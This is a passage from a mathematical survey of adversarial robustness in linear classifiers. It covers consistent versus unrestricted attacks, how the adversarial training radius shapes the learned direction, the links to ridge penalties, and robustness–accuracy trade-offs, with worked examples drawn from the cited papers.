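Under an ℓ2 limit, only the length of ŵ⊥ matters, but under other limits it makes a large difference whether ŵ⊥ is concentrated in a few coordinates or spread across all of them.

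Suppose the target uses a single coordinate. For an ℓ∞ attack, D is then the sum of the sizes of the model's weights on all the other coordinates. If one coordinate carries all of ŵ⊥, this sum equals its ℓ2 length. If ŵ⊥ has Gaussian weights on every coordinate, the sum is about 0.8√d times as large. An ℓ1 limit, which caps the total change over all coordinates, reverses the comparison, because D is then the size of the largest leftover weight. The formula gives these exposed shares at d = 784 and an alignment of 0.5:

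| Attack | ŵ⊥ spread over all coordinates | ŵ⊥ on one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.001 | 41% | 1.9% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.1 | about 23% | 98.5% |

Every model in the table has the same clean error, one third, so clean accuracy gives no hint of the difference.

Donhauser and colleagues studied the ℓ∞ case with a target that depends on only one coordinate. In their simulations, the ratio of the model's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm correlated strongly with its error under consistent attacks, which fits the formula.

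Sparsity slows the growth of exposure with dimension but does not stop it, because exposure depends on ε√d in the sparse model and on εd in the dense one. At d = 150,528 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, the sparse model's exposed share rises from 1.9% to 26%, while the dense model's is practically 100%.

If the target uses more than one coordinate, the model must weight them in the same proportions as the target, as well as putting no weight on the others. For example, a model with weights (2, 1) uses the same coordinates as a target with weights (1, 1), but a leftover of (0.5, −0.5) remains for the attacker.

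### Unequal variances

Equal variance in every direction is the least realistic premise, and the answer depends heavily on it. For Gaussian inputs with any covariance, Vilucchio and colleagues replace ‖ŵ‖₂/√d in the formula with the standard deviation of the model's score. The attacker's reach, εD, stays the same, but the margins can grow or shrink.

They compare two models with the same alignment. The target follows the direction in which the inputs vary most, and the variances of the other directions fall off as a power law. One model's leftover part ŵ⊥ lies on the next few high-variance directions, and the other's lies on the long tail of low-variance ones. They prove that the second model is always more exposed to ℓ2 attacks. Its leftover weights hardly affect the scores of natural inputs, so its margins are smaller, but an attacker can use those weights as effectively as weights on high-variance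 directions.

Here is the formula at d = 1,024, with an alignment of 0.5, a radius of 0.1 and a total variance of 1. In the two unequal cases, the i-th variance is proportional to 1/i, and the high-variance group has ten directions.

| Case | Clean error | Inputs with a consistent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | 33% | 99.4% |
| Unequal, ŵ⊥ on ten high-variance directions | 21% | 29% |
| Unequal, ŵ⊥ on the low-variance tail | 3.7% | 36% |

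With unequal variances, it is no longer true that almost every input has a consistent attack. The target's direction now carries 13% of the total variance instead of 0.1%, so typical margins are much larger. Dimension also matters far less, since the two exposed shares rise only to 37% and 46% at d = 150,528. These results depend on the target following a high-variance direction, and margins would be small again if it followed a low-variance one.

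The table also shows that clean error can be misleading, since the tail model makes about a sixth as many mistakes on clean inputs as the other unequal case but is more vulnerable to attack.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes an extreme form of this effect. For two-dimensional Gaussian data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting a boundary's weight vector from 9 to 81 degrees toward the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of points, because hardly any data lies in the region that the two boundaries classify differently.

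If the target follows the high-variance direction and the model tilts 81 degrees away from it, the model's clean error is about 0.2%. Yet by the Gaussian formula, an ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 0.5 has a consistent attack on 99.8% of inputs, even in only two dimensions. These attacks do move inputs hundreds of standard deviations along the low-variance direction, to places where no natural data lie. The true label there is arguably a matter of convention, but this objection is weaker for pictures, since people readily label images with faint patterns that no camera would produce.

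Tanay and Griffin also tested the role of dimension by interpolating MNIST images of threes and sevens from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. They added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine, which seeks a wide margin, on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 radius needed to make 99% of test digits misclassified rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the ℓ2 norm of the images, and the perturbations looked no fainter. In the equal-variance model, multiplying the dimension by 51 would have made that radius about seven times smaller relative to the input's norm.

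Many of these attacks may not have been consistent, because they were unrestricted and the perturbations resembled an average three minus an average seven. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that more coordinates alone make a classifier vulnerable. Interpolated pixels add coordinates but hardly any new directions in which the digits vary.

Their other example has 10,000 pixels and no adversarial examples. Each image is random noise on the left half and either all black or all white on the right. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class learned to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. Pushing an image to the boundary turns its right half grey, which a person would also call halfway between the classes. The model is nearly aligned with the target. The distance to the boundary is about 35, a large fraction of the images' typical lengths (about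 41 for the black class and 82 for the white one).

### A radius that shrinks with the dimension

If ε stays fixed as d grows, the attacker can always change an input by the same fraction of its length. This is roughly how researchers attack photographs. If a typical pixel value is about 0.5, a 224×224 RGB image has an ℓ2 length of about 194, and the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of about 3% of that length.

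In the equal-variance model, 3% of the length is about 12 times the typical distance to the true boundary, so an attacker could change the true class of practically every input. In real photographs, a change this small does not turn a panda into a gibbon. The true boundaries between photographs must therefore lie much farther from typical images than they do in the model, and the model's percentages are not estimates for image classifiers. The existence condition for linear classifiers does carry over, because it makes no assumption about the data.

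When Vilucchio and colleagues study trained classifiers, they hold the rescaled ℓ2 radius ε√d fixed instead, and the share of inputs with a consistent attack no longer tends to one. With ε√d = 1, that share is 61% at an alignment of 0.5, 34% at 0.9 and 11% at 0.99, whatever the dimension. An unrestricted attacker can flip 68% of inputs in all three cases. At this scale, even a moderate improvement in alignment removes many consistent attacks, so a training method that improves alignment can make a visible difference.

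## What training at a fixed radius does to a linear classifier

A classifier better aligned with the target leaves fewer inputs open to a consistent attack, so adversarial training helps only to the extent that it turns the model's weights toward the target's. Only the direction of ŵ matters, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes neither the classifier's answers nor any input's distance to the boundary. The effect of the training radius R on that direction depends on how R compares with two lengths that a defender can compute from the training data.

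### Solving the inner maximum

The loss of a linear model on a training example is ℓ(y⟨w, x⟩), where y⟨w, x⟩ is the signed score, positive when the model is right. The usual choices of ℓ, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−t)), are convex and fall as the signed score rises. The attacker therefore does the most damage by lowering the signed score as far as possible, and the dual norm measures how far that is. For training perturbations of ℓp norm at most R, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

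max over ‖v‖_p ≤ R of ℓ(y⟨w, x + v⟩) = ℓ(y⟨w, x⟩ − R‖w‖_q).

Adversarial training subtracts R times the dual norm of the weights from every signed score and then minimises the ordinary loss. For the weights (2, −1, 2) used earlier and R = 0.1, it subtracts 0.5 under an ℓ∞ limit and 0.3 under an ℓ2 limit. The amount is the same for every example because the worst perturbation depends only on the weights and the label. The attacker therefore moves all the examples of a class by the same vector. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) shows that under an ℓ2 limit the resulting objective is still convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

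Vilucchio and colleagues add a ridge penalty, λ times the squared length of the weights, which favours short weight vectors. The full objective is then

min over w of Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − R‖w‖_q) + λ‖w‖₂².

Under an ℓ2 limit, the signed score is ‖w‖₂ times the signed distance to the boundary. Subtracting R‖w‖₂ therefore has the same effect as moving every example a distance R toward the boundary, or across it if the example started less than R away.

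### A weighted average of length R

For ℓ2 perturbations and no ridge penalty, a short calculation shows where the weights point. The gradient of the loss on example i is its slope, ℓ′, times the vector yᵢxᵢ − Rw/‖w‖₂. At a minimum other than w = 0, these gradients add up to zero. Dividing by the sum of the slopes gives

Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢ = R ŵ/‖ŵ‖₂,

where the aᵢ are positive, add up to one and are proportional to the steepness of the loss on each example. The vector yᵢxᵢ is the input itself if its label is +1 and its mirror image through the origin if its label is −1. So the trained weights point along a weighted average of these vectors, and that average has length exactly R. Examples with low signed scores count for more, because the loss is steeper there.

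Equal weights give the plain average of the yᵢxᵢ, whose length we call L. By a standard duality result, the shortest weighted average has length γ, the largest margin. This is the greatest distance that a boundary through the origin can keep from the nearest training example while classifying every example correctly. As R rises from γ to L, the weights shift from the examples nearest the boundary toward an even spread over all of them.

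This example has ten training points in two dimensions, and the target depends only on the first coordinate. The product yx is (1, 0) for nine of the points and (0.1, 0.5) for the tenth. The largest margin is 0.486, and the average of yx is (0.91, 0.05), which has length 0.911. The angles below follow from the condition above.

| Training radius R | Angle between model and target |
|---|---|
| below 0.486 | 61° |
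| 0.5 | 47° |
| 0.6 | 25° |
| 0.7 | 15° |
| 0.8 | 8° |
| just below 0.911 | 3° |
| 0.911 or more | no direction, all weights are zero |

The tenth example lies close to the true boundary and far out to one side. At small radii, it determines the classifier's direction almost alone, and a larger radius reduces its influence. The condition has no solution in the top and bottom rows, so those rows need separate arguments.

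### Radii below the largest margin

Suppose the training data are separable, meaning that some linear boundary classifies every example correctly. Noiseless data are always separable, because the target's own boundary classifies them correctly. Let R be less than γ, and let the ridge penalty λ shrink to zero.

In the best directions, every signed score stays positive after the subtraction, so lengthening the weights always lowers the loss, and the length of ŵ grows without limit as λ shrinks. For weights with direction u and a large length t, the logistic or exponential loss on example i is about e^(−t(yᵢ⟨u, xᵢ⟩ − R)). The example with the smallest margin dominates the sum when t is large, so the best direction maximises the smallest margin minus R. Since R is the same for all directions, this is the same maximum-margin direction that ordinary training, with R = 0, ends at. Under these conditions,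 adversarial training leaves the same inputs open to consistent attacks as ordinary training.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove the same for gradient descent with the exponential loss and no ridge penalty. They also find that the two kinds of training converge at different speeds. After T steps of ordinary training, the error in the direction falls only like 1/log T. With adversarial training it can fall about as fast as 1/√T, if the defender sets R closer to γ as the planned number of steps grows. At a fixed R, their upper bound on the error is of order (γ − R)/log T, which improves on ordinary training only by a constant factor.

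In practice, training stops after a finite number of steps, so adversarial training may well end closer to the maximum-margin direction. This reduces consistent attacks only if that direction is better aligned with the target than the directions gradient descent passes through on the way, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is.

For noiseless Gaussian data with n = 10d, a calculation in the limit of high dimension gives γ of about 0.10/√d. At d = 784 this is about 0.0036, far below the attack radius of 0.1 used in the earlier examples. (A margin of κ/√d is possible if some angle θ satisfies E[max(0, κ − |G| cos θ − Z sin θ)²] ≤ (d/n) sin² θ, where G and Z are independent standard normal variables.) If enough labels are noisy, no boundary separates the data, and this regime does not exist.

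### Radii between the margin and the average

A larger training radius improved the model's direction in the ten-example set, but it can worsen it for noiseless Gaussian data. As R approaches L, the model's direction approaches that of the plain average of the yᵢxᵢ. With d = 784 and n = 7,840, this average is about 22 degrees from the target's direction, while the maximum-margin direction is about 9 degrees from it. At an attack radius of 0.1, 34% of inputs have a consistent attack when the model has the maximum-margin direction, compared with 70% when it has the average direction.

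The two data sets differ in how useful the examples near the boundary are. Without noise, these examples carry most of the information about where the boundary lies, and averaging discards it. If they are outliers or have wrong labels, the model should not rely on them, and a larger radius corrects this. An intermediate radius, slightly above γ, may also be best, where the model relies mostly on examples near the boundary but not on just a few of them.

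With the exponential loss, a suitable ridge penalty can reach any direction that ℓ2 adversarial training reaches. The inner maximum multiplies the whole training loss by e^(R‖w‖₂). This factor is constant among weight vectors of a given length, so adversarial training and ridge training both pick the vector of that length with the lowest ordinary loss. R and the ridge strength λ therefore affect the direction only through the length. For general norms, Li and colleagues state that once R exceeds the largest margin in the attack norm, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with an explicit penalty on the dual norm of the weights.

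With other losses the match is not exact, because subtracting R‖w‖₂ also changes where examples fall on the loss curve. But the radius still mainly penalises weight vectors with a large norm.

### Radii at or above the length of the average

Once R reaches L, the best weights are all zero. To see this, note that a convex function lies on or above its tangent line. With c = −ℓ′(0), which is positive for the usual losses, ℓ(t) ≥ ℓ(0) − ct for every t. Write x̄ for the average of the yᵢxᵢ. Averaging the inequality over the training set gives

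average loss ≥ ℓ(0) − c(⟨w, x̄⟩ − R‖w‖₂) ≥ ℓ(0) + c(R − L)‖w‖₂.

The last step uses ⟨w, x̄⟩ ≤ L‖w‖₂. If R ≥ L, no weights achieve a lower loss than ℓ(0), the loss of the zero vector. If R < L, a small step from zero along x̄ lowers the loss, so L is the exact threshold. A ridge penalty does not change this threshold, because near zero the penalty is much smaller than the reduction in loss.

For noiseless Gaussian data, one can calculate L from two contributions. Along the target's direction, yx is always positive, with an average of √(2/(πd)). In each of the other directions, yx averages to zero apart from sampling noise with variance 1/(nd), and about d such directions contribute 1/n in total. So

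L ≈ √(2/(πd) + 1/n).

At d = 784 and n = 7,840, this is 0.031. A defender who expects attacks of radius 0.1 and trains at R = 0.1 gets a model whose weights are all zero, so it scores every input zero.

More data does not help, because with unlimited data L falls to √(2/(πd)), which is below 0.1 for every dimension from 64 upward. With only 50 examples, L is about 0.144, so training at this radius does produce weights, but most of that length is sampling noise, and the alignment with the target is only about 0.2.

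For any fixed R, the model therefore learns nothing once d is large enough. In high dimension, an unrestricted attacker can reach the boundary of any linear classifier from almost every input, so no weights can do well in the worst case. Scoring every input zero then gives a lower loss than being confidently wrong on most of them.

The useful radii for this data set therefore lie between 0.0036 and 0.031, and even the largest is less than a third of the attack radius. These numbers depend on the equal variances. If the two classes had averages far apart, L could be much larger, and training at the full attack radius could work.

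### Other attack norms and matching penalties

Under an ℓ∞ limit, adversarial training subtracts R times the ℓ1 norm of the weights from each example's signed score, which can change the learned direction even when R is below the largest margin. Suppose the only training examples are (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. Ordinary training gives the direction (2, 1). With ℓ∞ training at a radius R below 1, the reduced score is (2 − R)w₁ + (1 − R)w₂ for positive weights, so the best direction is (2 − R, 1 − R). At R = 0.5, this is the direction (3, 1). From R = 1 up to the largest margin, 2, the second coordinate gets no weight.

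If the target uses only the first coordinate, the angle between the learned and target weights shrinks from 27 degrees to 18 degrees and then to zero as the training radius grows, and consistent attacks disappear. If the target has weights (2, 1), ordinary training already recovers its direction, and adversarial training makes consistent attacks possible. So ℓ∞ training suits targets that depend on few coordinates.

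According to Li and colleagues, when the radius R is below the largest margin in the attack norm, the limiting direction minimises the ℓ2 norm of the weights plus a multiple of their dual norm, subject to a signed score of at least 1 on every example. As R approaches that margin, the direction approaches the one that maximises it. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this moves the solution from the usual maximum-margin direction toward sparser ones.

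A defender can also match the explicit penalty to the attack. Among models that fit the training data equally well, one with a smaller dual norm keeps the data farther from its boundary in the attack norm. Vilucchio and colleagues give a related reason for consistent attacks. A consistent attacker's reach is ε times D, where D is the dual-norm distance from ŵ to the line through the target's weights. D is never larger than the dual norm of ŵ, so penalising that norm limits D even if the defender does not know the target. The limit is loose for well-aligned models, because most of ŵ lies along the target's weights and that part does not count toward D.

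Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed support in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. They derive exact high-dimensional formulas for many combinations of attack norm and penalty, with isotropic Gaussian inputs, and find that the penalty dual to the attack can significantly improve both robust and clean error. The choice of penalty matters more as perturbations grow, especially when data are scarce. With few examples, many models fit the data, so the penalty has more influence on which one training selects. However, they measure standard robust error, so the improvement may partly be resistance to inconsistent attacks.

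Attacks can also have different budgets for different groups of features. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, divide the input into blocks, each with its own variance, importance to the target and exposure to attack. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation. With a single block and a large sample ratio, they find that all kinds of adversarial training perform the same. This follows from symmetry. If all directions other than the target's are alike, the weights align with the target once sampling noise has averaged out, and the radius changes only their length.

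The choice of defence does matter when there are several blocks. Tanner and colleagues identify directions that a defender can protect without losing accuracy, and others where protection reduces it. They also find that defending the non-robust features helps, and that protecting all features equally works well.

### Errors of the trained model

The three ranges of R describe how the direction changes, but not how many inputs a typical trained model leaves exposed. Vilucchio and colleagues give exact error formulas in the limit where the number of examples n and the dimension d grow at a fixed ratio α = n/d. They use the rescaled radii (ε̃ for the attack) because a fixed radius would flip almost every prediction.

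In this limit, the errors depend on the trained weights only through two numbers, m = ⟨w⋆, ŵ⟩/d and τ = ‖ŵ‖₂²/d. Let S be the signed score of a new input. For a noiseless target and training against ℓ2 perturbations,

- the consistent robust error tends to P(S < ε̃k√(τ − m²)),
- the consistent boundary error tends to P(0 < S < ε̃k√(τ − m²)), and
- the robust error tends to P(S < ε̃k√τ).

The constant k is 1 for ℓ2 attacks and √(2/π), or about 0.80, for ℓ∞ attacks, which fits the reported observation that ℓ2 attacks do more damage at the same rescaled radius. S has the same distribution as z₂ times the sign of z₁, where z₁ and z₂ are normal variables with variances 1 and τ and covariance m. Here z₁ stands for the target's score and z₂ for the model's.

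Apart from a factor of √d, √τ is the length of ŵ and √(τ − m²) is the length of ŵ⊥, the part of ŵ perpendicular to the target w⋆. Since w⋆ has length √d, the ratio √(τ − m²)/√τ is sin θ.

Tanner and colleagues, who derived the formula for the robust error, can find m and τ without training a model. They use a theorem about Gaussian matrices to replace the random data matrix with two random vectors, which reduces the minimisation over d weights to one over a few numbers. This leaves eight equations in eight unknowns. Simulations at d = 500 agree well with the theory.

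The robust error at one radius also gives the consistent robust error at another. A consistent attacker can lower the signed score by εD, and an unrestricted one by ε‖ŵ‖_q. With ρ = D/‖ŵ‖_q, the consistent attacker's reach is the same as that of an unrestricted attacker with radius ρε. Both errors count the inputs whose signed score is within reach, so

E_cns(ε) = E_rob(ρε).

Vilucchio and colleagues prove this for Gaussian inputs in any fixed dimension, and the counting argument also works for other data. For ℓ2 attacks, ρ is sin θ. The table gives the errors from these formulas at ε̃ = 1.

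| Alignment | Clean error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 37% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 12% | 68% |

The robust error barely changes after the first row because it cannot fall below 68%, the share of inputs within reach of the boundary. The boundary part of this error rises from 41% to 64%, because a more accurate model has more correct answers for an unrestricted attacker to flip. The consistent boundary error falls from 36% to 8%.

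This matches what Vilucchio and colleagues find for trained models. All the errors they report fall steadily as the sample ratio α grows. The robust error and the consistent robust error start at the same value, but the consistent robust error falls faster.

Their curves do not show how much adversarial training contributes to the decline. In the caption, they describe the training as "non-robust" with optimal regularisation, but in the appendix they write that they tuned the training radius and the ridge penalty jointly to minimise whichever error they were plotting. Isolating the effect of the radius would require comparing these curves with curves for the best ridge penalty at R = 0. They trained against ℓ2 perturbations throughout, which is nearly equivalent to ridge training, so the difference would probably be small.

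### What tuning can fix and what only data can

Vilucchio and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a trained model is misaligned. The algorithmic gap is how much worse its alignment is than that of the best model obtainable from the same data. A better radius, penalty or loss can reduce this gap. The statistical gap is the misalignment of that best model, and no training method can remove it without more data or more knowledge of the target.

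The best model is the Bayes-optimal one, which averages all the targets that could have produced the training labels, weighting each by its probability. Its alignment is below one at every finite α because many slightly different targets fit the same labels. As α grows, its clean error falls in proportion to 1/α but never reaches zero.

For noiseless Gaussian data and large α, the standard formulas give a clean error of about 0.44/α for the Bayes-optimal model and about 0.50/α for the maximum-margin model. At α = 10, d = 784 and an attack radius of 0.1, a consistent attack exists on about 30% of inputs for the Bayes-optimal model and 34% for the maximum-margin model. The best possible tuning would thus protect only about one in eight of the inputs exposed under the maximum-margin model. The algorithmic gap can be much larger for other methods, such as the plain average, for which a consistent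 attack exists on 70% of inputs.

Consistent attacks are therefore irreducible in this model, but the argument assumes that the target weights can take a continuous range of values. If the learner knows that every weight is +1 or −1, for instance, then above a critical value of α the data can determine the target exactly, and the statistical gap closes. Sparse targets can also allow exact recovery.

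The 1/α rate gives a rough estimate of how much data safety would take. A clean error of 0.44d/n corresponds to a sin θ of about 1.4d/n. The earlier condition for an exposed share of 5%, ε√d · sin θ ≤ 0.063, then requires

n ≥ about 22 · ε · d^1.5.

At ε = 0.1, this comes to about 49,000 examples for d = 784 and about 130 million for d = 150,528. The calculation is a heuristic because it uses an error rate that holds when α stays fixed as d grows, whereas here α has to grow like √d. It also assumes equal variances.

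Label noise makes the requirement steeper. With noisy labels, the angle typically shrinks only like √(d/n), and the same reasoning gives an n that grows like ε²d². This is compatible with good results on the standard robust error. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, cites a known rate of d/n for the excess robust error, the amount by which a model's robust error exceeds the lowest possible, under strong assumptions such as data from two Gaussian classes. For well-separated classes, this known rate improves to 1/n, which does not depend on the dimension. ("Consistent" in his title means that the method approaches the best possible robust error as data accumulate.)

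Near the best direction, the excess error normally grows with the square of the angle, so an excess of order d/n still permits an angle of order √(d/n). A model can therefore have very nearly the best possible robust error while many inputs are still vulnerable to consistent attacks.

With few assumptions about the data, Dohmatob finds that the best guaranteed rate for linear classifiers is about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

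### Whether training reaches the minimum

So far, we have assumed that training finds the exact minimum of the solved objective. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating it, and the outcome depends on how the defender updates the model.

Charles and colleagues consider a defender who keeps all the adversarial examples from earlier rounds and, in each round, picks any linear classifier that correctly classifies every example so far. Even with two original examples, on opposite sides of the origin, the margin can stay small for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension. This is because each round rules out only a small range of directions, and a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many well-separated directions. If the defender instead takes gradient steps on the adversarial examples, the number of rounds needed for a margin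 of R is polynomial in 1/(γ − R), whereas ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many.

Adversarial training may also never converge if the defender discards the old adversarial examples and refits the model completely in each round, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Suppose the average of some feature is +0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the model gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it down in the positive class and up in the negative class, and the averages become −0.2 and +0.2. Refitting to these data makes the weight negative or zero. If it is negative, the attacker shifts the original feature the other way, the averages become +0.4 and −0.4, and the next model gives it a positive weight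 again.

With enough features of this kind, the model keeps relying on them and its weights never converge. In a synthetic experiment with 10,000 training examples, Balcan and colleagues found that the alternating method produced a model with perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

The cycle arises because the defender responds to an attack on the previous model. If the defender instead substitutes the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimises it, the perturbation changes along with the weights, and every feature whose average the attacker can cancel gets a weight of zero. This is also the only model in equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the defender gains by changing strategy. Dropping these features protects against the standard attack, but it reduces consistent attacks only if the target does not use those features either. Otherwise, dropping them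 turns the model away from the target.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyzes how the model changes during training as well as where it ends up. For stochastic gradient descent with a fresh Gaussian example at every step, he derives differential equations that predict the learning curve as the dimension grows. Most of his detailed results concern least squares, where the model predicts a number rather than a class.

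In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the optimum, where every prediction is exact and the updates are zero. With adversarial perturbations, no constant rate guarantees this. The perturbations leave an error on every example even at the optimum, so each update there pushes the weights away again.

When the process converges, Sabelli shows that the limiting weights solve a ridge regression problem whose penalty depends on the attack radius and the learning rate. So for ℓ2 perturbations, the link between adversarial training and ridge penalties also appears in the dynamics. If the inputs have equal variance in every direction, a ridge penalty shrinks all weights in the same proportion and leaves the direction of the limit unchanged. If the variances are unequal, it shrinks the weights on low-variance directions the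 most. This helps against consistent attacks if the target doesn't depend on those directions, but tilts the model away from the target if it does.

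## How the radius trades against accuracy

More data reduces the sampling noise that tilts a trained model away from the target, but the training radius can lower accuracy even with unlimited data. To isolate this effect, suppose the defender knows the full distribution of inputs and labels and only has to choose a radius.

### When there is no trade-off

Suppose that every perturbation available to the attacker keeps the true label, and that the model class contains the target h⋆, the classifier that always gives the more likely label. Then for any classifier h,

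E_rob(h) ≥ E_clean(h) ≥ E_clean(h⋆) = E_rob(h⋆).

The first inequality holds because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. The second holds because no classifier has lower clean error than one that always picks the more likely label. The target's clean and robust errors are equal because no allowed perturbation changes its output. So the target has the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error, and any classifier that matches its robust error must also match its clean error.

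In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) call the gap between robust and clean error the boundary error. Under the two assumptions above, the target's boundary error is zero.

Adversarial training minimises a loss rather than the error, so the argument needs perturbations that keep the target's score, not just its label. For a linear target with a logistic link, one of the cases that Vilucchio and colleagues cover, the weights w⋆ minimise the average logistic loss. A perturbation that keeps the target's score also keeps its loss, so the same chain of inequalities holds for the loss. But a perturbation that keeps only the label can push the score close to zero and raise the target's loss, and some other model may have a lower worst-case loss.

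For a linear target, no norm ball meets the stricter condition, because every ball includes perturbations along w⋆. A ball can still keep every label if the data leave a wide enough gap around the true boundary. (With few samples, even consistent perturbations can hurt accuracy, but that is a separate problem.)

### Weak features under an ℓ∞ attack

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example of a trade-off that persists even with unlimited data. In a version with Gaussian features, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every feature has variance 1. One strong feature has mean 2y, and each of 900 weak features has mean 0.1y. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2.

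The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean. Its signed score has mean 4 + 9 = 13 and standard deviation √13 ≈ 3.6, so its clean error is 0.016%. The attacker can lower the score by 0.2 × (2 + 90) = 18.4, which is more than the mean, so the robust error is about 93%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean error of 2.3% and a robust error of 3.6%.

No classifier has a robust error below 3.6%. The attacker can always move each weak feature by 0.1 toward the other class, so that its mean is zero in both classes and it carries no information about the class. The attacker can also move the strong feature by 0.2, which lowers its mean to 1.8. The best possible error on the resulting data is 3.6%.

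Adversarial training finds the best direction at each radius R. Among weight vectors of a given length, the loss is lowest when the mean signed score after the attack is highest. The solution subtracts R from each feature's mean and drops features whose mean is R or less. The table uses the same radius for training and attack.

| Radius | Angle from the most accurate classifier | Clean error after adversarial training | Robust error after adversarial training | Robust error of the most accurate classifier |
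|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7° | 0.016% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 19° | 0.03% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 56° | 2.3% | 2.9% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 56° | 2.3% | 3.6% | 93% |

The price is negligible at small radii and rises steeply as the radius approaches 0.1, the mean of the weak features.

In the original example, the strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the attack radius is at least twice the mean of the weak features, any classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under such an attack.

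The proof compares two groups of inputs with identical distributions but opposite labels. The first is the 5% of clean inputs whose strong feature points to the wrong class and whose weak features point to the right one. A very accurate classifier must follow the weak features on these inputs. The second group consists of inputs whose strong feature is right, after the attacker has reversed the means of their weak features. The classifier cannot distinguish the two groups, so it follows the weak features again and misclassifies the second group.

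### Are these attacks consistent?

In the Gaussian version, the true log-odds of the positive class are 2⟨μ, x⟩, where μ is the vector of feature means. For a typical positive input the log-odds are 26, or about 200 billion to one in favour of the positive class. The attack of radius 0.2 lowers the log-odds by 36.8 to −10.8, or about 49,000 to one against the positive class. The attack is inconsistent because it changes the target's score and even its most probable label.

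The most accurate classifier has the same weights as the target, so no consistent attack works on it. Adversarial training at R = 0.2 makes some possible. The trained model uses only the strong feature, so an attacker can shift its output by lowering that feature by 0.2, and can keep the true odds unchanged by raising every weak feature by 0.0044. A consistent attacker can therefore shift the output as far as an unrestricted one, and training raises the consistent robust error from 0.016% to 3.6%.

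This conclusion depends on counting the weak features as part of the true rule. They belong to the target as Vilucchio and colleagues define it, because they affect the probability of the label. But Tsipras and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may rely on brittle features that people ignore. If people judged the class by the strong feature alone, an attacker could shift only the weak ones by 0.2 and fool the most accurate classifier on about 92% of inputs, without people seeing any change of class. Adversarial training would then be the right remedy.

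Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust. The experiment supports their account of which features each method uses, but does not show whether the discarded pixels matter to the true class.

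### Why an ℓ2 attack can leave the direction alone

Under an ℓ2 limit, there is no trade-off on the same Gaussian data. An attacker with radius ε lowers the signed score by ε‖w‖₂, and with unit variances ‖w‖₂ is also the score's standard deviation. Every linear classifier's score therefore falls by ε standard deviations, and the most accurate classifier is still the most robust. At a radius of 1, its robust error is 0.46%, compared with 16% for a classifier that uses only the strong feature. These attacks also change the true odds, so a ball can contain inconsistent perturbations without creating a trade-off between the two errors.

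Unequal variances bring the trade-off back. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a simplified form of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and gives the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and covariance Σ. At an ℓ2 radius ε below ‖μ‖₂, its weights are

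(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε.

When Σ = I, this is μ/(1 + τ), which has the same direction as μ. Otherwise, τ acts like a ridge penalty and mainly reduces the weights on low-variance features.

Suppose there are two features, one with mean 1 and variance 1 and the other with mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. The second predicts the class better, since its mean is three standard deviations from zero, but an attacker with radius 0.5 can easily reverse its sign. The most accurate classifier has a clean error of 0.08% and a robust error of 94%, while the best robust classifier has a clean error of 11% and a robust error of 27%. Here τ is about 0.68, far larger than the second feature's variance.

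### Perturbations that change the class

When Gaussian classes overlap, an input's label is uncertain even before the attack, and the attack changes the odds of each label. If the radius is large enough, the attack can also move an input to a point that clearly belongs to another class, and a robust model has to keep its prediction the same even then.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance adversarial example as an input whose perturbation changes the true label but not the model's answer. Standard robust error uses the original label, so it counts the unchanged answer as correct.

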